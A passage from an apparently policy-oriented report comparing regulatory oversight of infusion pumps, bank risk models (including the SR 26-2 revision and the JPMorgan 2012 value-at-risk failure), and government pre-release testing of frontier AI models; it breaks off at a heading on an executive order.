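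A full case layers many such claims to support the claim that the whole pump is safe. The FDA also recommends a separate argument that the maker's search for hazards was complete. FDA reviewers compare the case with reports of problems from pumps already in use, so the maker doesn't choose all the evidence they consider.

The table applies static analysis and a safety assurance case to several faults.

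| Fault | Static analysis of the code | Safety assurance case |
|---|---|---|
| The program writes past the end of a list | Likely to find it | Reveals it only if the evidence includes code analysis or a test that triggers the fault |
| A sensor failure and a battery alarm interfere with each other | May find it, especially if the cause is a race condition | Reveals it if the maker or a reviewer thinks of the combination |
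| The keypad registers one zero as two | Probably misses it, because the code can be valid and still fail to ignore the repeated signal | Should cover it, because the FDA lists this hazard in its guidance |
| A nurse enters pounds instead of kilograms | Misses it | Tests with users may reveal it |
| The maker sets the maximum dose too high | Misses it | A reviewer may notice that the clinical evidence does not support the limit |

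A safety assurance case would have been a better tool than code analysis for questioning MCAS, because Boeing would have had to supply evidence for its assumptions about pilots. But the manufacturer writes the case and may leave out test results that contradict its argument. Code analysis depends less on the manufacturer's honesty if the regulator has the complete code and runs the analysis itself. Much of this advantage is lost when the manufacturer runs the analysis and sends the regulator the results.

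The FDA piloted safety assurance cases in 30 infusion pump submissions between April 2010 and August 2012. Manufacturers took longer to answer the agency's questions, but more pumps were cleared and fewer manufacturers withdrew their submissions. The FDA's review time did not change significantly. The agency did not report whether the pumps caused fewer injuries.

Inspections let the FDA partly check what manufacturers write. The agency began inspecting pump manufacturers in November 2011 and visited all 20 that were then registered and making pumps. Under the 2014 guidance, it may also inspect a manufacturer before clearing a new pump, for example if the pump uses new technology or has been changed to correct failures. It can withhold clearance if it finds serious violations of the quality rules.

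The FDA says that inspection findings have improved, but pumps have continued to fail. Chen (2026), in *FDA Infusion Pump Recalls*, a review on a commercial website, counted 1,180 recall events in the agency's records, 189 of them in Class I. Software and alarm defects dominated the most serious recalls. We cannot tell whether pumps have become safer by comparing this total with the 87 recalls that prompted the initiative, because Chen's count includes implanted pumps and covers a different period.

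## How bank supervisors examine models, including those bought from vendors

Banks use mathematical models to decide who gets a loan, value bonds and estimate how much they might lose in a recession. American supervisors examine each bank and expect it to understand and check the models it uses, including any it has bought. They do not approve most of these models before banks use them.

Suppose a bank buys a model that estimates how likely each loan applicant is to default, and the vendor keeps the formula and code secret. The bank's staff test the model and write a report, which an examiner reads. If the examiner finds the report unconvincing, they complain to the bank, which must then get an answer from the vendor, limit its use of the model or stop using it.

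The people checking a vendor's model work for the bank that buys it, whereas the FAA's designees often work for the manufacturer. A bank that relies on a bad loan model loses money, so it has an incentive to look for faults. Boeing's designees did not have this incentive. But the bank's incentive is imperfect, because a model that understates risk lets it lend more and report better results for a while. The vendor may also refuse to show the bank how the model works.

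Three federal agencies supervise banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve supervises bank holding companies and the state-chartered banks that have joined it, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervises most other state-chartered banks. State agencies also examine state-chartered banks.

### The power to examine banks and their suppliers

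Section 481 of Title 12 of the U.S. Code lets OCC examiners make "a thorough examination of all the affairs of the bank" and question its officers under oath. Section 1820 gives the FDIC's examiners similar power and requires a full on-site examination of every insured bank at least once a year, or every 18 months for smaller banks in good condition. Neither section mentions models or source code, but "all the affairs" plainly covers a program the bank uses to make loans, and there is no exception for trade secrets.

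A bank that resists an examination takes a large risk. Corruptly obstructing one is a federal crime punishable by up to five years in prison, and supervisors can also impose fines and issue orders. The bank will also need its supervisor's consent the next time it wants to merge or open a branch. Bank supervisors keep this leverage for as long as the bank operates, whereas the FAA and the FDA have the most leverage before they approve a product.

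The Bank Service Company Act extends this power to suppliers. Under section 1867(c) of Title 12, when a bank outsources certain services, the supervisor may examine that work as if the bank were doing it on its own premises. The bank must notify the supervisor of the arrangement within 30 days. The services include bookkeeping, accounting, "statistical" and similar functions, so the Act probably covers a vendor that scores loan applicants on its own computers. It is less clear whether it covers a vendor that licenses software for the bank to run itself, because that vendor may not be providing a continuing service.

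Supervisors have used this power mainly on large companies that process payments and keep accounts for many banks, and they may never examine the maker of a specialised loan model.

### What examiners read

Examiners mostly read the bank's documents about its models. Until April 2026 the main statement of what those documents should contain was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued in 2011. The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024) is a later copy of the version that the FDIC adopted in 2017. It describes several records that would help an examiner follow the loan model through the bank:

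- The model inventory lists every model, its purpose, its inputs, any limits on its use and the dates of past and planned checks. An examiner can use it to choose which models to look at.
- The development documents explain the method, the data and the main assumptions. They should be detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with the model to understand how it works. For a vendor model, the bank should get equivalent documents from the vendor.
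- The validation report sets out what the bank's checkers examined, what weaknesses they found and whether the bank needs to limit the model's use.
- Internal audit reports show whether the checks really took place and whether the people who did them were competent and independent.

Examiners have the legal power to read the code of a model that a bank wrote, but the guidance did not ask banks to submit it. The guidance made the bank responsible for ensuring that the code was correct, allowing only approved people to change it, and logging every change for later audit. An examiner could therefore ask for the log and the test results without reading the code. This is close to the FDA's practice with device software.

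Examiners using this method depend on the bank to keep honest and complete records, a weakness that mattered in JPMorgan's 2012 trading losses. But they can also compare validation reports from different banks, which no single bank can do. If they see the same vendor's model at six banks, one bank's report may describe a fault that another bank missed.

### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

On 17 April 2026, the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with a shorter document, SR 26-2, which the Federal Reserve published as *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC also withdrew the model risk booklet in its examiners' handbook, according to its notice.

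Both documents describe the same three parts of model validation, the bank's check that a model is soundly built and performs as expected. The bank assesses the model's conceptual soundness, meaning whether its design, assumptions and data make sense. It monitors the model in use, in case customers or markets change. It also compares the model's predictions with what happened, which is called outcomes analysis.

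Both SR 11-7 and SR 26-2 also rely on "effective challenge", which means criticism by objective experts who can get a model changed. SR 11-7 explained that this takes incentives, competence and influence. For example, a checker whose bonus rises with the volume of lending has the wrong incentives, and one whom the head of lending can ignore has no influence, however well they understand the model. SR 26-2 lists expertise, independence and standing instead, but gives much less detail about how to achieve them.

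The main differences are these:

| Matter | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks concerned | The FDIC generally did not expect it to apply to banks with less than $1 billion in assets | Most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion |
| What counts as a model | Any quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to produce estimates | Only "complex" methods, and no longer those that apply only mathematical theories; simple spreadsheets and rule-based software are out |
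| Who validates | Generally people who neither built nor use the model and have no stake in the result | The rigour of the review matters more than where the reviewers sit in the organisation |
| How often | A review at least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |
| Code | Quality checks, restricted access and a log of changes | No specific advice |
| A bank that does not follow it | "All banks should confirm that their practices conform" | Non-compliance brings no supervisory criticism |
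| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

The guidance may still be relevant to a bank below the $30 billion line if it has many complex models, and a bank above the line can examine some models less closely. Under SR 26-2, a bank should judge a model's importance by its purpose and its exposure, meaning how much business depends on it. If the bank decides that a model is immaterial, it may do little more than list the model and monitor its performance.

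The most important change in SR 26-2 is probably the statement that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". The guidance also states that it sets no enforceable standards. SR 11-7 was not binding law either, but banks treated it almost as if it were. Under a footnote in SR 26-2, supervisors may still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice.

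Suppose an examiner finds that the bank has not validated its loan model for three years. Under SR 11-7, the examiner could cite the missed annual reviews. Now the examiner would also have to argue that using an unchecked model for so many loans is unsafe. That may be easy if the bank uses the model for most of its lending decisions, but it will be harder if the model has produced good results so far. SR 11-7 warned, however, that validation matters most in good times, when risk estimates can become too optimistic.

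### The arguments for and against the looser guidance

Supporters of the change thought that examiners and banks had turned advice into a checklist. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's summary, banks had spent heavily on fixed validation cycles, documentation and organisational structures. Industry feedback and OCC comments indicated that people were applying the guidance more rigidly than intended, especially at community banks. A small bank's two or three qualified people may do more good studying its most important model closely than writing annual reports on 40 minor ones.

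Industry groups also wanted to use new technology sooner. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025), which represents retail banks, told the White House science office that SR 11-7 was still an effective foundation for managing models, including AI. But the guidance was nearly 15 years old, and the association argued that clarifying it would lower barriers to adopting AI. This was a smaller complaint than the eventual changes might suggest.

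Part of the case against the newer guidance is that it puts less emphasis on independence. Orrick describes this as a notable shift from SR 11-7, which dealt in detail with reporting lines, pay and the explicit authority to challenge a model's developers. Boeing's designees knew about some of the dangers of MCAS but worked for managers with a stake in their conclusions. A rigorous review is certainly better than a separate department that does nothing, but judging rigour takes an examiner with the skill to redo much of the review, while a supervisor can check an organisation chart fairly easily.

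The OCC and FDIC say their new standards for warnings and enforcement should focus examiners on material financial risks instead of process and documentation, according to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's senior Democrat has asked regulators to abandon such limits on examiners, saying they could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with risks from AI.

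The looser approach is easy to defend for minor models, but less so for an important model whose workings the examiner sees only through the bank's paperwork. In that case, missing paperwork may be the only visible sign that nobody understands the model. The agencies can still examine everything, but they have made it harder for an examiner to object when the paperwork is missing. It is too early to tell whether banks now validate their models less carefully.

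### Generative and agentic AI

SR 26-2 does not cover generative AI, which produces text, images or code, or agentic AI, which can carry out tasks with some independence. The agencies called these models "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks should use their general risk management to decide which controls to apply to them. The guidance still covers other machine-learning models, such as those that score loan applications.

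The exclusion leaves banks without specific federal guidance on the models they probably understand least. An American Banker opinion article, *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, objects that bankers must work out the problems of agentic AI for themselves. Another, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that banks must still manage the risks. Both can be right. The exclusion makes some sense because SR 11-7's annual reviews suited models that changed once a year, and a bank may now use a chatbot whose developer changes it every few weeks.

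When the agencies issued SR 26-2, they planned to publish a request for information on model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. The OCC (2026) promised it "in the near future". Almost three months later, on 9 July, the consultancy note *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (CRA, 2026) still described the request as planned. The agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December.

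By June, examiners had already begun to ask about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. In September, the umbrella group for state supervisors published questions, documents and risk tiers that state examiners may use. State agencies supervise about 79 per cent of American banks (Pape (2026), *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). The same month, a group of state attorneys general urged Congress to take the opposite approach from the federal agencies, which had excluded agentic AI from their guidance that year (Pape (2026), *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*).

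On 4 November the OCC gave its examiners a framework for generative and agentic AI. Following a recent executive order, the OCC (2026) uses the term "super intelligence" for what other agencies call AI. It suggests that examiners consider what could go wrong and how much people supervise the system before considering how advanced the technology is. A simple program that can move money may be more dangerous than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write memos.

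The framework covers 16 subjects, including testing, data, vendors and the bank's ability to stop a system that misbehaves. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, it creates no supervisory expectations or enforceable standards. Examiners can use it to ask better questions about AI, but it gives them little to cite against a bank with poor answers. Most of the framework's advice describes what a bank "may" do. For example, a bank may record what an AI agent can do, which data it can reach and when a person must approve its actions. A bank may also adjust how often and how independently it checks a vendor's model that changes continuously.

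### When the vendor withholds code, data or method

SR 11-7 and SR 26-2 both accept that a bank may have to validate a model without access to its internal workings. They differ on how hard the bank should push the vendor.

SR 11-7 told banks to require vendors to provide "developmental evidence" explaining a product's components, design and intended use. Vendors should also provide test results and state the model's assumptions, limits and problematic uses. The bank should find out what data the vendor used and whether the data were representative of the bank's own customers. If the vendor withheld code and details of how it built the model, the bank could rely more on sensitivity analysis, which changes the inputs to see how the output responds, and on benchmarking, which compares the model with another model or source of data.

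The bank was also supposed to keep as much knowledge in-house as possible and prepare for the vendor closing or ending the contract. A bank that had accepted a score without understanding it would struggle to replace the model.

SR 26-2 notes that some components of a vendor model may be proprietary, so the bank may not receive "the underlying code, data, or methodology" that it would have for its own model. The same principles still apply. Sound practice includes understanding the vendor model's conceptual soundness, design, development data and performance, and then monitoring its results. The bank can validate the model itself or hire someone else to do it. The new guidance no longer tells banks to require particular evidence from vendors or to plan for losing the model.

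A bank that has received neither the data nor the method behind a vendor's model will have trouble understanding the model's development data and conceptual soundness, and SR 26-2 does not explain how it should manage. The specific demands in SR 11-7 may also have helped banks negotiate. A small bank could tell a large vendor that its supervisor expected test results and that it could not buy the product without them. Under SR 26-2, the vendor can reply that the supervisor no longer expects any specific evidence.

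A vendor that will not show its code to a bank might let a specialist outside validator examine it under a strict confidentiality agreement. Banking has no general equivalent of the FDA's device master file, so each bank and vendor would have to arrange this themselves.

The agencies are separately revising their guidance on all kinds of suppliers. Comments on the proposal are due by 16 December 2026, and the final version will not be binding, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

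### Checking a loan model without its code

The bank in the example has 10,000 loans, and the vendor's model predicts that 2 per cent of the borrowers will default within a year. The bank cannot see the formula, but it can wait and count. It expects 200 defaults:

10,000 × 0.02 = 200

At the end of the year, 260 borrowers have defaulted. Some difference is normal, just as 100 tosses of a fair coin rarely give exactly 50 heads. The standard deviation measures how large a difference to expect by chance. If the defaults are independent, so that one borrower's default makes another's no more likely, it is:

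√(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = √196 = 14

The bank saw 60 more defaults than the model predicted, a gap of more than four standard deviations (60 ÷ 14 ≈ 4.3). If the model were right, 260 or more defaults would occur by chance only about once in 40,000 years. The bank can therefore conclude, without reading the code, that the model has failed.

The conclusion depends heavily on independence. In a recession many people lose their jobs at once, and their defaults rise together. Even a tiny correlation of 0.001 between each pair of loans would raise the standard deviation to about 46:

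√(196 × (1 + 9,999 × 0.001)) ≈ 46

The extra 60 defaults would then be only 1.3 standard deviations above the expected number, which is unlucky but not astonishing. Before blaming the vendor, the bank should therefore check whether other lenders also had a bad year.

Suppose they did not. The bank still does not know why the model failed, so it divides the loans by type of borrower:

| Borrowers | Loans | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults | Gap in standard deviations |
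|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 8,000 | 120 | 124 | 0.4 |
| Self-employed | 2,000 | 80 | 136 | 6.4 |
| All | 10,000 | 200 | 260 | 4.3 |

Almost all the trouble comes from self-employed borrowers. The bank can now try sensitivity analysis by entering an imaginary self-employed applicant and changing only the income. If the predicted risk is the same at $2,000 a month as at $8,000, the model probably doesn't use income for self-employed applicants.

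There are at least three possible explanations. The bank's computers may be sending the income in the wrong field, which the bank can check for itself. The vendor may have built the model from the records of people with regular salaries, and the bank would need information about the development data to confirm that. Or a programmer may have made a mistake, which someone would have to look for in the code. Outside tests can narrow the possibilities, but the bank may need the vendor's help to identify the cause.

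The bank can get another clue by benchmarking the vendor's model against a simple model built from the bank's own earlier loans. If the simple model would have predicted 250 defaults, the data probably contained warning signs that the vendor's model missed. If it would also have predicted 200, the borrowers' circumstances may have changed. As SR 11-7 cautioned, a disagreement between two models does not prove which one is wrong.

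In the meantime, the bank can stop using the model for self-employed applicants, have a person review those applications, or add a margin to the predicted risk. A regulator can insist on limits like these even when it cannot find the cause of a fault.

This method has two drawbacks that better statistics cannot remove. The first is delay, because the bank learned of the problem only after making the loans. SR 11-7 recommended early warning measures for this reason. With them, the bank might have noticed after three months that unusually many self-employed borrowers had missed a payment. Orrick lists these measures among the details the agencies left out of SR 26-2.

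The bank also needs plenty of outcomes to compare with the model's predictions. Two hundred defaults a year are enough to show that a loan model is inaccurate, but the bank has almost no outcomes for checking a model of a financial crash expected once in 50 years. The less often a reviewer can test a model's predictions, the more the reviewer needs to know about its assumptions, data and method, the details a vendor is most likely to withhold.

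### Secrecy and legal privilege

Bank examinations are among the most secret work that American regulators do. Information that a supervisor creates or obtains in supervising a bank is called confidential supervisory information. It belongs to the supervisor, and the bank may not disclose it without consent except where the rules allow. The OCC has proposed a new category that would cover examination reports, supervisory letters, investigation files, internal agency memos and other records, according to Morrison Foerster's *Monthly Deposits* (2026).

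The bank generally still owns its business records after an examiner has read them. The bank can show its validation report for the loan model to an auditor or to the vendor. But depending on its supervisor's rules, it may need permission to tell the vendor that an examiner criticised the model. Another bank thinking of buying the same model will normally not hear of the criticism.

In the summer of 2026, the FDIC and the OCC proposed letting banks share supervisory information without advance permission in more cases. Morrison Foerster's *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information* (2026) welcomes the proposals because current procedures have caused friction for banks, their technology partners and their advisers. The comment period closed on 5 October.

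The public has little chance of obtaining such records, because Exemption 8 of the Freedom of Information Act covers material contained in or related to reports on the examination, operation or condition of financial institutions that are prepared by or for a supervisor. Unlike Exemption 4, it is not limited to business secrets, so it also protects the examiner's opinions and calculations.

Courts have read Exemption 8 broadly. In *Consumers Union v. Heimann* (1978), the D.C. Circuit applied it to the parts of examination reports on banks' compliance with a consumer lending law, although these revealed little about whether the banks were sound. The court gave two reasons for the exemption: publishing an examiner's doubts could start a run on a healthy bank, and banks would be less open with examiners if they expected their answers to be published. The first reason has no close parallel for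 aircraft or insulin pumps, but the second could apply to any regulator that depends on frank conversation.

A bank may also worry about lawsuits. For example, its lawyers might write a memo warning that the loan model may discriminate against some applicants. Attorney-client privilege protects the memo, but a client can lose that privilege by showing the document to an outsider. If showing the memo to an examiner waived the privilege, a rejected applicant could demand a copy, and the bank's lawyers would advise it to show the examiner as little as possible.

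Congress dealt with this problem in 2006. Under section 1828(x) of Title 12, a person who gives information to a banking agency as part of supervision does not waive any privilege against anyone else. The examiner can read the memo, and the bank can still refuse to give it to the applicant. The section applies to "any person", so it should also protect a vendor that submits privileged material to a banking agency. It does not create any new privilege, so the vendor's source code would normally still depend on trade secret law.

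These rules restrict what people may do with the information, but they cannot prevent theft. In July 2026 the bank regulators announced that they would limit the sending and storage of highly sensitive information, partly by reading it at the bank. They also promised to tell banks within 72 hours if their data was compromised (Sanneh, 2026, *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data*). *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks* (Pape, 2026) points out that this promise is in an unenforceable memo, while a binding rule requires banks to report their own serious breaches within 36 hours.

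## JPMorgan's 2012 trading losses: what examiners knew about the risk model

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6.2 billion on one portfolio of credit derivatives. The OCC had about 65 examiners stationed at the bank. That January, the bank replaced the model that measured the portfolio's risk, and the reported risk fell by half. Routine reports to the OCC mentioned the change, but the examiners did not ask about it.

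A task force of JPMorgan Chase managers reported on the losses in January 2013, and the bank summarised its findings in a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The task force was frank about errors in the model but said less about the bank's dealings with its supervisors. The main source on those dealings is *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, a March 2013 report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, whose staff had the bank's emails and interviewed both bankers and examiners.

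### The portfolio and value-at-risk

The bank's Chief Investment Office invested about $350 billion in deposits that the bank had not lent out. Most of the money went into fairly safe bonds. The office also ran the Synthetic Credit Portfolio, which traded credit default swaps. In such a swap, one side pays a regular fee, and the other pays out if a borrower defaults. The office mostly traded swaps on indexes, each covering many companies.

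The bank described the portfolio as a hedge, meaning it should make money when the bank's loans went bad. In December 2011 senior managers told the office to reduce the capital the portfolio tied up. Closing positions would have meant accepting losses, so the traders added positions that were supposed to offset the old ones. The portfolio's net notional value, the amount of debt its contracts covered after subtracting opposite positions, rose from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion three months later.

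JPMorgan measured the risk with value-at-risk (VaR), an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely. The bank calculated VaR for one day at 95 per cent confidence, so a VaR of $100 million would mean that it expected to lose more than that on about one trading day in 20. VaR does not measure how much more the bank might lose on those days.

In the simplest version of the calculation, daily gains and losses follow a bell curve, and the VaR is 1.645 times the standard deviation. For a $1 billion position whose value typically moves by 1 per cent a day, that gives:

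1.645 × 0.01 × $1,000 million ≈ $16.5 million

The result depends directly on the estimate of how much prices move. Someone who mistakenly puts the daily movement at 0.5 per cent will get a VaR of about $8.2 million for the same position.

### January to May 2012

In mid-January the portfolio pushed the Chief Investment Office over its own VaR limit and, for four days in a row, pushed the whole bank over its $125 million limit. Chief executive Jamie Dimon and the bank's chief risk officer approved raising the bank's limit to $140 million until the end of the month. Meanwhile, the office pressed the bank's model reviewers to finish reviewing a new VaR model.

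JPMorgan's reviewers approved the new value-at-risk (VaR) model on 30 January 2012. The Chief Investment Office's reported VaR fell overnight from $132 million to $66 million, although its traders had not halved their positions. The traders could now add to the portfolio and stay within the VaR limit.

Other measures still showed trouble. In February a separate calculation put the portfolio's worst-case loss over a year at $6.3 billion, a number the office's risk managers thought was "garbage". It was close to the eventual loss partly by luck, but it should at least have made someone doubt a VaR that had just halved. From January to the end of April, the office breached its risk limits more than 330 times.

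The portfolio lost $100 million in January, $69 million in February and $550 million in March. On 23 March Ina Drew, who ran the office, told the traders to stop trading. By then the positions were too large to sell quickly without moving prices against the bank.

On 6 April news organisations reported that a JPMorgan trader in London, nicknamed the "London Whale", was making enormous trades. On 10 April the office estimated its loss for the day at $6 million, then raised the estimate to $400 million about 90 minutes later. On 13 April Dimon dismissed the press stories as a "tempest in a teapot", and the bank published its first-quarter results using the new model.

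On 10 May, the bank revealed losses of about $2 billion. It also went back to the old model and corrected the VaR it had published in April.

| VaR of the Chief Investment Office | New model | Old model |
|---|---|---|
| At the change of model, late January | $66 million | $132 million |
| Average for the first quarter | $67 million | $129 million |

In July the bank also cut its reported first-quarter profit by $459 million after concluding that it could not trust the traders' valuations of their positions. The loss figures that managers saw in February and March had therefore also been too low.

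### Spreadsheets and a wrong divisor

The task force found that the new model ran on a series of Excel spreadsheets, and that employees copied and pasted data by hand from one to the next. Its developer had never built a VaR model before and had little help. He also reported to the traders whose risk the model measured.

One formula contained a simple arithmetic error. To measure how much a rate had changed, the spreadsheet should have divided the difference between the new and old rates by their average. It divided by their sum instead. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the two calculations would give:

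- intended: 10 ÷ 105 ≈ 9.5 per cent
- actual: 10 ÷ 210 ≈ 4.8 per cent

The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so dividing by the sum halved every change the spreadsheet measured this way. That made the market look less volatile than it was and lowered the VaR. The error may not explain the whole fall from $132 million to $66 million, because the new model also used a different method and the task force could not establish when the error entered the spreadsheet.

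The bank had a separate group to review models. The group considered the manual process prone to error but approved the model on the understanding that the office would automate the work, which it never finished doing. The reviewers also asked for only limited tests of the model against past results and did not study the test results closely. The task force found some evidence that they had hurried because of pressure from the office.

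SR 11-7, issued nine months earlier, called for reviewers with enough influence to get a model changed. JPMorgan's reviewers did not work for the traders and found a weakness in the model, but they let the office use it before the weakness was fixed. An examiner who checked only whether the reviewers were independent of the traders would probably have been satisfied.

Reading the code would have been more useful here than with the 737 MAX, because the error was simply a wrong divisor in a formula. But an examiner could have found reason to doubt the new model without opening the spreadsheet. The bank still had the old model, and comparing the two models' results for the same positions on the same day would have shown the gap.

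### What the OCC received

After an examination in 2010, the OCC told the bank to document the Chief Investment Office's investment policies and decisions better. Drew objected strongly and told an examiner that the bank's senior managers already knew what the office was doing. The OCC did not make sure that the bank complied.

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that the bank had told the OCC very little about the Synthetic Credit Portfolio before 2012. Standard reports combined the portfolio with the rest of the office's investments, so gains on $350 billion of bonds could hide a large loss on derivatives. In late January 2012 the bank told examiners that it planned to shrink the portfolio. The portfolio then tripled in size, and nobody at the bank corrected the examiners' impression that it would shrink.

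But the OCC did receive warnings in the bank's routine risk reports, which recorded the VaR breaches in January and mentioned the new model and its effect. The OCC then did not receive the Chief Investment Office's monthly management reports for February and March, and its examiners did not notice until after the press stories in April.

When the OCC finally asked about the trades, the bank gave general assurances and portfolio-wide figures, which the examiners at first accepted. On 4 May, less than a week before the public announcement, the bank told the OCC by phone that the portfolio had lost about $1.6 billion.

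The examiners could have demanded much more, and sooner:

| What the examiners had | What they could have requested | What it would probably have shown |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of VaR breaches in January | The positions behind the breaches | A portfolio that was growing, despite the plan to shrink it |
| News that a new model would sharply reduce the VaR | The reviewers' report, and both models' results for the same day | A manual process that the bank's own reviewers distrusted |
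| No monthly reports for February and March | The missing reports | Losses at the office |
| Assurances in April | The portfolio's daily gains and losses | Losses that were growing fast |

None of these requests required new legal powers, and most were for documents the bank already had. Thomas Curry, then head of the OCC, acknowledged at the Senate hearing that his agency had missed warning signs.

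### Did the bank withhold information?

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations accused the bank of avoiding OCC oversight and misinforming the agency. JPMorgan admitted serious mistakes but said its senior managers had acted in good faith and had not meant to mislead anyone. On the April results call, the chief financial officer, Douglas Braunstein, had told investors that the bank was "fully transparent to the regulators". Drew told the Senate hearing that members of her London team had hidden the true size of the losses from her.

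The bank's defence is partly right. It reported the breaches and the change of model, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to hide everything, and some of its managers were misinformed too. But Braunstein's claim was wrong, because the OCC lacked the monthly reports and a detailed account of the positions. The bank also knew that the portfolio was growing when the OCC expected it to shrink.

In an earlier dispute, Dimon stopped the investment bank's daily profit and loss reports to the OCC for about two weeks. The bank said it was worried about leaks, but examiners told the subcommittee's staff that Dimon thought the OCC was getting too much information. The reports covered a different part of the bank, so stopping them did not hide the Whale's trades. The episode does show that a bank could stop sending its supervisor regular information and leave the supervisor to argue for getting it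 back.

Resident examiners had better access than the FAA engineers who reviewed the 737 MAX. They worked in the bank's offices all year, and the bank's routine reports contained signs of trouble. But like the FAA, they relied on the company they oversaw to point out which changes mattered. A large bank produces far more reports than 65 examiners can read closely, and an unexplained change of model is easy to miss when the bank also reports that risk has fallen.

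The record therefore supports two modest rules. Companies should have to tell their supervisor about important changes without being asked, as aircraft makers have had to do since 2020. Supervisors should also decide in advance which events will trigger a request for more documents, such as a missing report or a new model that halves the reported risk. The first rule depends on the company's honesty, but the second would have worked at JPMorgan even though the bank disclosed so little, because examiners already had the information that should have prompted them to ask for more.

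### Orders, fines and changes in supervision

The OCC and the Federal Reserve issued their first orders on 14 January 2013. The OCC found that the bank's internal controls had failed to identify and prevent the trading, and it cited unsafe and unsound practices and violations of law. The bank agreed to correct the deficiencies but neither admitted nor denied the findings (OCC, 2013).

The Federal Reserve Board (2013) ordered the parent company to keep improving its risk management, finance and internal audit. American Banker's *Are Regulatory Orders Against JPMorgan Just a Slap on the Wrist* quotes the Fed's list of deficiencies, which includes poor oversight of how the bank validated the Chief Investment Office's models. Senior managers had also failed to raise problems with the board of directors in a way that let it consider them properly.

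These orders carried no fine (Associated Press, 2013). JPMorgan Chase told investors that it had already begun or completed several of the required changes, because its own task force and a committee of its directors had recommended similar ones.

The fines came later that year. In September the bank agreed to pay about $920 million:

- $300 million to the OCC
- $200 million to the Federal Reserve
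- $200 million to the SEC
- £137.6 million, then about $220 million, to Britain's Financial Conduct Authority

In October the bank agreed to pay another $100 million to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives. The total was about a sixth of what the bank lost on the trades. The SEC also required the bank to admit wrongdoing, which was unusual at the time.

The British case dealt most directly with candour. British financial firms must disclose anything the regulator would reasonably expect to be told, even if it has not asked. The Financial Conduct Authority fined JPMorgan partly for breaking that rule. In 2016 it fined Achilles Macris, the London traders' former supervisor, £792,900 for not being open with it about the portfolio. American prosecutors charged two of the bank's former London employees with hiding losses but dropped the cases in 2017.

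In 2014 the OCC adopted enforceable standards for risk management at large banks, including independent risk managers and closer oversight by directors. The Volcker rule, which limits banks' trading on their own account, also became stricter about hedges. The final version, from December 2013, required a bank to identify the specific risks a hedge was meant to reduce. The Chief Investment Office had kept few records that could have met that requirement.

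The Federal Reserve's inspector general found that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had recognised risks in the Chief Investment Office years earlier and planned to examine it, but never did (Federal Reserve OIG, 2014). A reorganisation in 2011 then moved many of the staff who knew the bank best. The New York Fed had not discussed these risks with the OCC, which could have carried out the examination instead.

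## What access governments now have to frontier AI models

JPMorgan's examiners could have demanded almost any document in the bank but did not ask for the ones that mattered. Governments that evaluate frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, often rely on developers to let them test models before release. Neither American federal law nor British law obliges a developer to hand over a model for testing. European officials have had the power to demand one only since August 2026.

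### The Commerce Department's testing agreements

The main civilian evaluator in the United States is a small centre at the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 2026 the government renamed it from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has agreements with five developers. The first two were Anthropic and OpenAI, which promised NIST access to their major new models before and after public release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and reported that CAISI had renegotiated its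 earlier partnerships. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models.

Developers frequently give the centre models with reduced or removed safeguards. A publicly sold model will usually refuse to help someone break into a computer network, so testers learn little about whether it could. They can test that ability directly with a version that does not refuse. Ordinary API customers cannot normally get such a version.

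Experts from other agencies may take part in the evaluations. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, which helps when test questions are too sensitive to send to a developer's computers.

The public knows much less about the other terms. NIST's announcement runs to five paragraphs and leaves out three important matters:

- **Weights.** Testing in a classified setting might mean that the developer installs a copy of the model on government machines. It might also mean a secure connection to machines that the developer controls. NIST has not said which.
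- **Documents.** The agreements support "information-sharing", but NIST does not mention training records, the developer's own test results or its internal safety analyses.
- **Retention.** NIST gives no rule on how long the centre keeps a model, the model's answers or anything else it receives.

The announcement also does not explain how a developer can end its agreement or what would happen if it did. The Congressional Research Service noted that the first two agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing.

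### Executive Order 14409

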